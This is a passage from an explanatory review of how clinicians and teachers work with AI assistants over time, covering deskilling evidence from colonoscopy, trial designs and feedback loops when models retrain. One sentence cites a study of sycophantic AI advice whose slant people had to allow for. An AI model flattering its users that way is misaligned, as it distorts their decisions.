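The clinicians also seem to have made fewer errors before seeing the advice. The share of visits with an initial red alert, which marks a serious problem, fell from 45% to 35% over the 11 weeks. AI Consult commented only after the clinician had written something, so these initial alerts were about work it had not yet influenced on that visit.

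Changes to the tool could explain part of this fall. During the first month, Penda adjusted the alert thresholds to avoid overwhelming clinicians, which could have reduced alerts even if nobody's work improved. But AI Consult also ran silently for the clinicians without access, and red alerts for their treatment plans did not decline, according to Citizen Digital's *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*. If Penda used the same thresholds for both groups, the adjustments cannot explain the difference between them.

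Coaching is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many serious problems uncorrected as those without it. Penda then had respected colleagues coach them, and showed each clinician how often they left a red alert unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. Unresolved alerts fell substantially. Only the group with the tool received this coaching and feedback, so the study cannot show how much they learned from the assistant and how much from colleagues.

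Some of the improvement may also have come from better record-keeping rather than better care. A missing vital sign triggered a red alert, so a clinician who had always taken temperatures but not always recorded them could avoid the alert by typing in the number. Like the assistant, the physicians who rated the visits saw only the notes.

The assistant also changed, though not by learning. After clinicians gave feedback, Penda's team cut the average response time to under three seconds and stopped the tool from asking for tests that the clinics did not offer. Everyone with access got the same revisions, so AI Consult remained a fixed assistant. In practice, mutual adaptation may often mean that clinicians learn from a tool while a team adjusts it to suit them.

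*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) describes a later randomised trial of AI Consult, which enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April 22 and July 16, 2025. According to the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, the tool improved clinical decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, co-author Bilal Mateen says treatment failures are rare in primary care and estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

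The trial's main comparison was between clinicians with and without the tool, so it does not show whether clinicians kept improving from early to late weeks. It began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same clinic network. About half of the clinicians in that study had just spent 11 weeks using AI Consult. Any of them who had to work without it in the trial may have kept their better habits, which would make the tool look less useful than it was.

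The closest record for teachers is from the Stanford course, where use of the retrained model's drafts rose unevenly over five assignments.

### Ratings are a poor guide to progress

In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 48 university students in 17 teams through five weeks of short problem-solving sessions. Each team had an AI teammate that joined the chat under certain conditions, such as when a member fell silent. In nine teams, the AI questioned quick agreement and raised points the group had missed. In the other eight, it encouraged quiet members to speak but offered no solutions. The AI did not remember individual students, so it could not adapt to them.

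Students rated the encouraging AI as less helpful than the questioning AI in every session. Students on teams with the encouraging AI also rated their teamwork lower than students on the other teams did at first, but they rated it higher by the end. Researchers who ran only the first session would have concluded that the questioning AI was better on both measures.

The encouraging AI may not have caused the improvement. Some students described it as an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man", and the teams that found their AI least helpful improved most, so members may have grown closer by coping with an unhelpful AI. Nixon and colleagues also revised both versions of the AI after the first session and had to leave out a later session because of a technical fault. They did not measure whether the teams solved the problems better.

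Students rated the AI as more helpful in sessions where it wrote more, and their earlier trust in AI did not predict their ratings. If clinicians judge assistants the same way, they may undervalue one like Wolczynski and colleagues' adviser, which gives advice only when it predicts that the advice will improve the user's decision.

A shorter study found no significant change. Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, asked 25 physicians and four medical students in Portugal to rate an AI that answers clinical questions with cited sources. Their average agreement that it had helped them make better decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.07 on the first day and 4.25 on the fifth. But the number of people answering fell from 27 to 12, and the ten who answered every day showed no significant trend.

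This is weak evidence that pairs don't improve. Five days is a short time, and ratings that start above 4 have little room to rise. The study had no comparison group and did not check the decisions themselves. All its authors were affiliated with the company that makes the tool.

### Do short experiments underestimate pairs?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that researchers are too pessimistic about this synergy because their studies rarely give participants a chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 studies in the discouraging meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten studies gave such feedback in at least some conditions, and only three of those tracked how people's use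 of the AI changed from one decision to the next.

The table shows how pairs compared with the better partner alone, in standard deviations. A positive number means that the pair did better.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its advice | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Only the −0.31 is clearly different from zero. The evidence that feedback helps is tentative across all studies, but stronger where the AI explained its advice (estimated difference 0.60, 95% interval 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

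Explanations and feedback could plausibly complement each other. Suppose a radiologist sees from an explanation that the AI based its answer on a shadow near a rib, then learns from feedback that the answer was wrong. After a few such cases, she can learn to distrust the AI when it relies on that kind of shadow. With explanations alone, she may find the AI convincing every time.

However, no study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Only 24 results involved both feedback and explanations. Berger and colleagues also examined three studies with data on every decision and found that participants learned to follow a more accurate AI over time, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

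Whether short experiments underestimate how much clinicians and teachers improve with an assistant depends on the feedback they get at work. Many clinicians learn the outcome late or never, so an experiment without feedback may resemble a clinic more closely than one with it. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning. A radiologist could use an assistant for years without finding out which of her overrides were right, and a long study of her work might find no more improvement than a short one. A hospital could change this by regularly showing her the cases where she and the AI disagreed, along with any later biopsy results.

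### Why a better model can make a worse pair

An expert's knowledge of an assistant is useful only while the assistant stays the same. Suppose version 1 of an AI is wrong on 20 of 100 cases, all of a kind the doctor can recognise, such as scans from an old machine. She learns to ignore the AI on those scans and gets 16 of them right herself. She accepts its answers on the other 80, which are all correct, so together they get 96 of the 100 cases right.

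The developer then releases version 2, which is wrong on only ten cases. It now reads the old scans correctly, but its errors are scattered among the 80 cases where she trusts it. If she keeps her old habit, the pair scores 86.

| Out of 100 cases | Version 1 | Version 2, old habit | Version 2, always accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, correct | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Pair correct on the 20 old scans | 16 | 16 | 20 |
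| Pair correct on the other 80 cases | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Pair correct on all cases | 96 | 86 | 90 |

Although the AI has improved by ten points, the doctor and the AI together have got worse by ten. Telling the doctor that the AI has improved on old scans would recover only four of those points. The other six are lost because she can't recognise the cases where version 2 fails, as she could with version 1. Even if a version were always right, the pair would score 96 if she went on ignoring it on the old scans.

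Bansal and colleagues (2019) identified this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They proposed training a new version with an extra penalty for mistakes on cases that the old version got right:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on cases the old version got right).

A larger λ makes the update safer for existing users but may make the AI less accurate overall. In the example, this method might produce a version that is wrong on 12 of the old scans and right on everything else. It would score 88 alone, two points below version 2, but the pair would still score 96. The doctor would gain nothing from the update until she learned which old scans the AI now reads correctly.

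Adaptive assistants are especially prone to this problem because each round of learning is an update. The Stanford model changed after every assignment, and an assistant that learned from one doctor's corrections could change every night. The doctor would be trying to learn where it fails while her own corrections kept changing where it fails. Fixed assistants can have this problem too, since their developers also replace the underlying model. Penda designed AI Consult to make switching models easy.

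Moghaddam and Alipour found that researchers who propose ways for assistants to adapt rarely specify how to check an update, activate it or undo it. They recommend testing each new version silently beside the old one, releasing it only if it passes a check, and keeping the option to go back. But version 2 would pass a check of the AI's accuracy alone. To predict the fall from 96 to 86, the developer would also need a record of when this doctor accepts or overrides advice, and would have to apply those habits to the new version's answers.

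### How to measure change over time

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice. Only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or lasted after people lost access. To separate these possible changes, Wang and Baiocchi compare people with different histories of exposure to the algorithm at the same moment. The numbers here are invented.

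| Clinician's history with the assistant | Accuracy today |
|---|---|
| Has never had it | 70% |
| Gets it for the first time today | 77% |
| Has had it for six months | 80% |
| Had it for six months and loses it today | 74% |

The "global effect" is the benefit of having had the assistant all along compared with never having had it, which here is 10 points. It has two parts:

global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

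The immediate effect is the assistant's effect on a first-time user, here 7 points. The habituation effect is what six months of experience adds, here 3 points. Wang and Baiocchi also define a "skilling effect", the difference that past use makes once the assistant is removed, here 4 points. A negative value would mean that past use had eroded the user's skill.

The same overall effect can call for different responses, depending on how the effect changes as clinicians gain experience with the assistant. If an assistant harms first-time users but helps experienced ones, a hospital should let clinicians practise with it before they use it on patients. If it helps at first but the benefit fades, clinicians may be accepting its advice too readily or ignoring it. The hospital could then offer refresher training or show advice only where it is most likely to help.

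In the Penda study, the benefit of AI Consult grew after the first month. Clinicians may have become better at using it, which would be habituation. But the software was also faster by then, so it might have helped a first-time user more in March than in January. If some clinicians had first received the tool in March, the researchers could have told these explanations apart.

In a crossover trial, half the clinicians start with the assistant and half without, and then they swap. This may look like a good way to measure the assistant's benefit, because it balances out ordinary order effects, such as everyone improving with practice. Studies in which everyone works alone first, such as the voice and brain tumour studies described earlier, don't have this protection.

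But swapping does not remove carry-over, meaning effects of the assistant that persist after people stop using it. As a result, the trial underestimates the benefit of an assistant that teaches its users and overestimates the benefit of one that makes them dependent. Suppose that each half of the trial lasts six months for the clinicians in the table. With the assistant, both groups score 80%. Without it, those who have never used it score 70% and those who have just given it up score 74%, for an average of 72%. The measured benefit is therefore 8 points, although the global effect is 10. If six months with the assistant had instead weakened the clinicians' skills, so that they scored 66% after losing it, the measured benefit would be 12 points.

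A break between the two halves of a crossover study helps people forget particular cases but won't necessarily erase what they have learned. The FeedbackWriter experiment with economics teaching assistants used this design. Those who had the AI for the first essay may have kept writing the kind of comments it suggested when they marked the second essay without it. If so, the experiment underestimated the AI's effect on students' revisions.

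Another common design randomizes, case by case, whether the clinician sees the advice. Wang and Baiocchi proved that this also gives a wrong estimate when people adapt. Suppose that using the assistant on every case would eventually raise accuracy by an extra 20 points, because clinicians learn to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the trial shows advice on only half the cases, they get half the practice and, in Wang and Baiocchi's model, half the extra gain, so the trial underestimates the long-run benefit by 10 points. If clinicians grow tired of bad advice and start ignoring the assistant, the trial can overestimate the benefit, because they see less bad advice than they would in normal use.

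Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. Some clinicians always have the assistant, some never do, some start using it at different dates, and some stop at different dates. At each date, the researchers can compare clinicians with all four histories in the table.

This design needs many clinicians. A trial with 12 monthly steps has 24 schedules, so it needs at least 24 people and realistically many more. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, the design needed about 830 people before it estimated the global effect more accurately than randomising each case did. The median trial in their review had 89 people. Clinicians also talk to each other, so those without the assistant may pick up habits from colleagues who have it. Hospitals may therefore have to randomise whole sites, which makes the trial larger.

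The method also assumes that the assistant stays the same throughout the trial, and Wang and Baiocchi leave co-adaptation to future work. Researchers could extend it by saving a copy of the original assistant and swapping partners at the end. Suppose a new clinician scores 75% with the original assistant and 78% with one that has adapted to an experienced colleague. The colleague scores 79% with the original and 85% with the adapted one. Of the 10 points between the lowest and highest scores, 4 would come from the colleague's experience and 3 from improvements to the assistant that also help the newcomer. The last 3 would come from how well the colleague and the assistant fit each other, and the hospital would lose those points if she left.

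## Do experts lose skill when an assistant helps them?

An assistant can leave an expert less able to work alone in several ways. Her skill may fade through long disuse. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, uses *deskilling* in this narrower sense. A trainee may never build the skill, because the AI does the part of the work that would have taught her. An expert may also stay as accurate as before but lose the knowledge that the AI lacks, and with it her value as a check on the AI. Fading is the easiest of these to notice, because the expert's current score can be compared with an earlier one.

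### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, polyps that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI was a fixed assistant that marked possible polyps on the screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the AI was switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

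The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, working without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% interval for this 6-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

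Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to support become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

### Why the cause is uncertain

A before-and-after comparison measures the effect of AI together with the effects of everything else that changed in between. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers could do little to correct for this because they didn't know why 37% of patients had been referred.

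Workload is another possible cause. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that busier doctors may have been hurried or tired. Data on how long they spent inspecting each bowel would have helped test this, but the researchers had none.

In an interview in The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk argued that a fall in several centres and among most endoscopists points to a genuine change in behaviour. But the suspension of screening affected all the centres at once. The fall was also very uneven. Among the five women endoscopists, detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 men it went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. By these figures, the five women account for about two thirds of the missing detections. Their initial rate was unusually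 high, and such rates tend to move back towards the average anyway. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the centres that started high.

The detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3%, which is also puzzling because it is lower than the 28.4% the doctors achieved before they had any AI. Perhaps their own vigilance had dropped so far that the AI only partly made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards this explanation, and suggest that randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. The simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the 6-point fall was not a loss of skill.

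*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also summarises critics' objection that other measures did not clearly fall. Adenomas per patient went from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance, and the number of advanced adenomas did not change. The latter result is weak evidence either way, since the doctors found only about six advanced adenomas per 100 patients.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose it in three months, and thinks their habits may have changed instead. If so, they could go back to looking as hard as before without the retraining that lost skill would require. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes giving a checking tool to teams in random order, to separate its effect from changes in patients and general trends. In their published reply to critics,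 Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for trials.

### Two studies that found no decline

The closest later test is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their figures are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

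| Detection rate | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced endoscopists | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. They tested doctors who had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days and may have made less effort on the days without it.

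The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning over the roughly two years the phases took, which could have hidden a loss.

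A study at a Japanese hospital is more like the Polish one, because its doctors kept alternating between rooms with AI and rooms without. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years and found no decline in detection rates in the rooms without AI. Doctors who started with high detection rates even seemed to improve. If alternating makes doctors put in less effort, detection rates should have fallen here too.

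This study wasn't randomised, however, and its two groups of patients may have differed. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of the patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team attributes the gap largely to unmeasured differences between the patients. Such differences could also have distorted the adenoma figures.

Neither later study found the decline seen in Poland, though neither can rule out a smaller one. Much longer exposure may still erode skills. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study of accountants who had used an automated system, not an AI one, for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

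### How much would a loss matter?

The harm to patients depends on how often doctors work without the AI. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before they had AI, and their unaided rate has since fallen to 22%. The table uses these invented figures to show how many of 1,000 patients would have an adenoma found, compared with 280 before AI.

| Share of procedures without AI | If AI raises detection to 34% | If AI raises detection to 30% |
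|---|---|---|
| 2% | 338 | 298 |
| 20% | 316 | 284 |
| 50% | 280 | 260 |
| 80% | 244 | 236 |

In general, patients as a whole are worse off once the share of procedures without AI exceeds

gain with AI ÷ (gain with AI + loss without it).

If the gain with the AI is 6 points and the loss without it is 6, the AI can be unavailable up to half the time before the losses outweigh the gains. If the gain is only 2 points, the limit is a quarter of the time. A hospital whose AI fails for one week a year would therefore still gain much more than it lost, although patients seen that week would be worse off. If the Polish figures were entirely due to the AI, there would be no gain to offset the loss, because detection was lower than before even with the AI on.

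The calculation leaves out the expert's role in checking the AI. A doctor who uses AI for every patient still needs enough skill to notice what the AI misses.

### Skills that never form

A trainee's work can look competent while she learns very little. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) uses "learning" only for a change that persists after a delay and under new conditions. A senior professional who takes up something new is in the same position as a trainee.

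Most experiments that take the help away have studied people outside medicine and teaching. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, and 191 of them, chosen at random, had an AI that would give them the solution if they typed "answer?". The AI then disappeared without warning. On three further problems, the people who had lost it did worse and were less persistent than those who had never had it. The test followed immediately, so annoyance at losing the AI may explain some of the difference.

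Shen and Tamkin's trial, which Lenharo also describes, gave 52 software engineers a coding task meant to teach them something. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without averaged 67%. The gap was especially wide on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the engineers with the assistant did not finish significantly faster, and those who delegated to it scored lowest. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who delegated may have cared less about learning.

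*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, has a similar problem. After the AI was removed, people who had asked for its help solved 3.42 items a minute and those who had not solved 3.86, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. A more reliable finding is that people's scores with the AI overstated how well they would do alone, so a supervisor who sees only assisted work will tend to overrate their unaided skill.

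The tool's design makes a large difference. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high school mathematics. Pupils with unrestricted AI did better in practice than pupils without AI, but worse when they then worked on their own. A tutor that guided pupils step by step largely prevented this harm, but that doesn't mean they learned more than they would have without it. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on exercise recommendations, people did better unaided after seeing explanations that contrasted two choices than after seeing ones that argued for a single choice.

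One study suggests that training with AI can instead improve doctors' unaided work. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with AI with three who had trained without it. Each then did 1,000 colonoscopies unaided. Those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained group also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss (12.5% against 7.1%), and seem to have spent about a minute longer looking.

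This compares six people who were not randomly assigned. In Norway, the rates of individual experienced doctors ranged from 12% to 37% before any of them had AI, so a 5-point gap between two groups of three could easily be luck. Still, the result is plausible. A trainee who sees a box on the screen must still steer the camera, look at the spot and decide what it is, while one who types "answer?" has nothing left to do. The trainee also learns a little from each box around something she had overlooked.

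### Knowledge that the AI lacks

An expert's errors and an AI's errors differ partly because the expert knows things that the AI doesn't. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) call this "unique human knowledge" and studied it in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* with a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation. People who received AI advice became more accurate individually, but their choices grew more alike and their unique knowledge shrank. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it.

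A group can become less accurate even when each member becomes more accurate. Suppose that five doctors each diagnose 70% of cases correctly, make their mistakes independently, and decide by majority vote. The majority is right in about 84% of cases, because three or more doctors are rarely wrong on the same case. If all five then always follow an AI that is right 80% of the time, each doctor gains 10 points, but the majority is now right in only 80% of cases, because the doctors are all wrong on the same ones.

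Doctors who converge in this way have not necessarily lost any skill. They may still know what the AI has missed but keep quiet because it sounds sure. Asking for their view before showing them the AI's would then recover that knowledge. But if they stop noticing such things because they never need to, they have lost some of the skill itself. Both problems have the same effect on the quality of a joint decision today.

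Later work suggests that convergence is hard to avoid, even with an assistant that tells each user what she already believes. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), sycophancy pushed choices apart, but the advice brought them closer together overall, partly because it still contained information and people allowed for its slant.

### Teachers

None of the classroom studies described earlier reported whether teachers became better or worse at working alone. In the FeedbackWriter experiment, half of the teaching assistants had the AI for their first essay but not their second. The other half worked without it on a different essay, so comparing the two groups' unaided comments would give only a rough measure of whether using the AI had changed their skill.

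The skills at risk are working out what a pupil has misunderstood and finding words that help. Tools differ in how much of this work they take over. Teachers using Tutoria still practise judging answers but not writing comments, while FeedbackWriter took over much of both. Tutor CoPilot prompted tutors to ask pupils to explain their thinking, a habit that could well outlast the tool, though nobody has checked whether it does. For now, both worry and reassurance about teachers' skills rest on analogy with software engineers and endoscopists.

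### When a lapse does no harm

Doctors do not need to keep every skill that an assistant can take over. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who can rely on the AI to spot polyps may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues compare this shift to the use of calculators and autopilot, and think it becomes unsafe only when a hospital fails to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading.

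That is a reasonable standard, but the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors put their attention to better use. Doctors might also relax where AI has gaps. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov note that current systems do not warn the endoscopist when part of the bowel never came into view. They also worry about sessile serrated lesions, which the Polish study left out of its main measure. Budzyń and colleagues agreed that any loss of skill could be greater for these lesions, since finding them takes more concentration.

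AI can also teach. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 radiology residents learned to read breast ultrasound. Average scores were 52 for those who learned with an AI aid, 54 for those taught by an expert, and 38 for those who studied alone. Results vary with the tool and the amount of practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* reports that medical students got better at finding hip fractures after training with AI on 100 cases, while others who trained on 15 chest X-rays with a less accurate AI did no better than a control group. In daily practice, the Kenyan clinicians described earlier made fewer initial errors over the months, though coaching may explain some of that.

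### What might prevent a loss

Yuichi Mori, an author of both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now." The usual proposal is to practice regularly with the AI switched off, which both letters recommend. *AI as Teammate* also calls restoring the lost practice the most straightforward remedy in principle.

The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that scheduled practice without AI would preserve doctors' skills. After the AI was introduced, the doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more than any hospital would schedule as practice. If their skills faded anyway, unaided work alone is not enough. They may also have needed to find out what they had missed, and doctors working without AI usually don't. If their skills did not fade, the case for scheduled practice loses its main evidence.

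Practicing without AI on real patients also puts them at risk. If AI raises detection by 6 percentage points, every 100 colonoscopies done without it leave about six more people with undetected adenomas. Doctors could avoid this by practicing in simulations, or on recorded procedures where they mark what they see before the AI shows its boxes.

Where the work allows it, an expert can answer before seeing the assistant's advice. This keeps her practising on every case and records her independent judgement. It suits a radiologist or a teacher marking essays better than an endoscopist, who sees the assistant's box on the screen while she is still looking. The evidence that answering first protects skill is indirect, and comes mainly from the mathematics pupils whose tutor guided them instead of giving answers. Answering first may also reduce accuracy somewhat. In the trial by Everett and colleagues,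 doctors who did so were slightly less accurate than those who saw the AI's analysis first.

Testing people without AI can reveal a loss of skill while there is still time to act, though testing alone does not preserve the skill. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track performance with and without AI as separate indicators. Hospitals would also need a comparison group to learn what caused any decline. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* suggests randomly giving some teams extra training to replace the practice they have lost, which would test both whether lost practice caused the decline and whether the training helps.

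### What adaptation could change

Almost none of the assistants in these studies adapted to their users, so we mostly have to infer how adaptation affects skill. It could easily make skill loss worse. Suppose a doctor is right about 90% of chest infections and 70% of rashes, and the assistant learns to advise her only on rashes. Her decisions improve at once, but the only cases she now handles alone are the ones she was already good at. If her unaided accuracy on rashes slips to 60%, she needs the advice even more, so an assistant designed for accurate decisions would keep giving it. Learning from her preferences could have a similar effect, since busy people often prefer the version that leaves them less to do.

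The assistant could instead use the same records to help her build skill. If she is weak on rashes, it could ask for her diagnosis first, show her how her reasoning differs from its own, and give less help as she improves. Support policies trained to promote learning have used similar approaches, with mixed results. Fügener and colleagues also propose personalising advice to preserve unique knowledge, and report that such measures worked well for both individuals and groups.

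To do any of this, the assistant needs data on how the doctor performs without it. If it always shows its advice on rashes first, it can't detect whether her unaided accuracy has fallen from 70% to 60% or risen to 80%. If she committed to an answer on a few cases a week before seeing any advice, the assistant would get that data and she would get some practice, provided that someone later told her which answers were right.

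## What happens when an assistant learns from decisions it has influenced?

When a doctor commits to a diagnosis before seeing any advice, the record shows her own judgement. Most records, however, contain the diagnosis she chose after reading the AI's suggestion. If developers treat that diagnosis as correct and train the next version on it, the assistant learns from its own earlier suggestions as well as from her judgement. The harm from this feedback loop depends mainly on how many of the assistant's errors the experts catch.

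Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 drafts, and 100 of them are wrong. Experts accept 78% of the drafts regardless of quality and correct any errors in the rest. This acceptance rate is close to the one on Tutoria, where teachers accepted 77.8% of drafts unchanged. At that rate, 78 wrong drafts enter the training data as approved answers. If the experts instead catch 90 of the 100 wrong drafts, 10 enter the training data.

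Now suppose each new version repeats the errors that experts missed and makes 30 new ones, perhaps because guidelines have changed. The table shows how many drafts per 1,000 are wrong.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts miss 78% of errors | 100 | 108 | 114 | 119 | 136 |
| Experts miss 10% of errors | 100 | 40 | 34 | 33 | 33 |

If experts miss a share m of the assistant's errors and each version adds n new ones, the number of errors settles at n ÷ (1 − m). Errors therefore don't have to keep growing when an assistant learns from decisions it has influenced. If the experts are careful, the assistant gets much better by learning from them.

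However, the developer may see the opposite. If she tests version 1 against the stored answers, every error the experts missed counts as correct. The assistant then appears 97.8% accurate with the careless experts and 91% accurate with the careful ones, although its true accuracy is 90% in both cases.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) analyses a system that adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by its own previous version in each round, then retrains on everything. If no version adds more than δ to the bias in its training data, the total amplification is at most

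δ × (m + k) ÷ m.

If δ is 1 percentage point, the limit is 2 points when people label half of the new examples and 10 points when they label a tenth. But the proof assumes that the model doesn't influence the labels people give. A draft that a hurried teacher approved is closer to a model's label than to a person's, even if the database records it under her name.

### When advice changes the outcome

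Developers could use patient outcomes instead of approval, but advice can change outcomes too. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. Her doctors switch to palliative care, she dies, and the prediction is recorded as correct.

Retraining can also cause problems when the original predictions were correct. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of a complication, and doctors give a preventive treatment whenever the predicted risk is above 30%. The treatment halves the risk, so the next version of the assistant, trained on these patients' outcomes, predicts a risk of only 20%. Doctors stop treating them, the risk returns to 40%, and the version after that recommends treatment again. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces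 bias* (2020) shows mathematically that simple retraining can produce this kind of oscillation, and that under such retraining a model that fits its data better can perform worse.

A hospital that monitors only how well a model separates high-risk from low-risk patients can also end up keeping a harmful model and retiring a helpful one. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) gives the exact conditions under which a model harms patients but still separates the two groups well once doctors are using it. Suppose 50 of 100 high-risk patients and 20 of 100 low-risk patients used to die. If doctors respond to the predictions by giving the high-risk group less care, 70 of them may die, and the model will seem better at telling the groups apart. If doctors give that group extra care instead and only 20 die, the model will look useless because both groups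 now have the same death rate.

### Retraining in simulation

Adam and colleagues simulated yearly updates of a model that predicts death within 48 hours, using about two decades of intensive care records. They assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm was recorded as a death. Performance deteriorated over the years, much faster for a complex neural network than for a simple model, because the network could memorise the false labels. Updating more often made little difference when training included all the old data, but did more harm when it used only recent data.

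In one variation, some false alarms were not recorded as deaths, as would happen if clinicians caught them. A model whose errors clinicians caught half the time, at random, deteriorated less than one that made half as many errors to begin with. This is encouraging for human review, but real experts don't miss errors at random. They are most likely to approve the mistakes they would have made themselves, so the next version will learn those mistakes.

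Vaid and colleagues ran another simulation using data from 130,000 critical care admissions. HealthDay (2023) reports that a mortality model's specificity, its ability to recognise patients who will survive, fell by 9 to 39 percent after retraining. Vaid and colleagues also simulated hospitals that introduced a second model after the first or ran two at once, and found no way of updating that always worked. An assistant can therefore learn from decisions that another company's AI influenced.

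Another study using hospital records, reviewed in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), found that repeated updates can increase false alarms while the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients stays stable.

Clinical text may also degrade when models learn from AI-written notes. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), researchers trained successive models on AI-written text, and physicians edited the resulting hospital discharge summaries until they were acceptable. The physicians kept less of the AI's text with each generation of model, and little of it by the end. The training loop was artificial, though, and the decline would probably be slower in a hospital where clinicians correct every note before it is used for training.

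### People can learn the AI's bias

The feedback loop can also change the people whose judgements the AI learns from. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people to look briefly at groups of 12 faces and say whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

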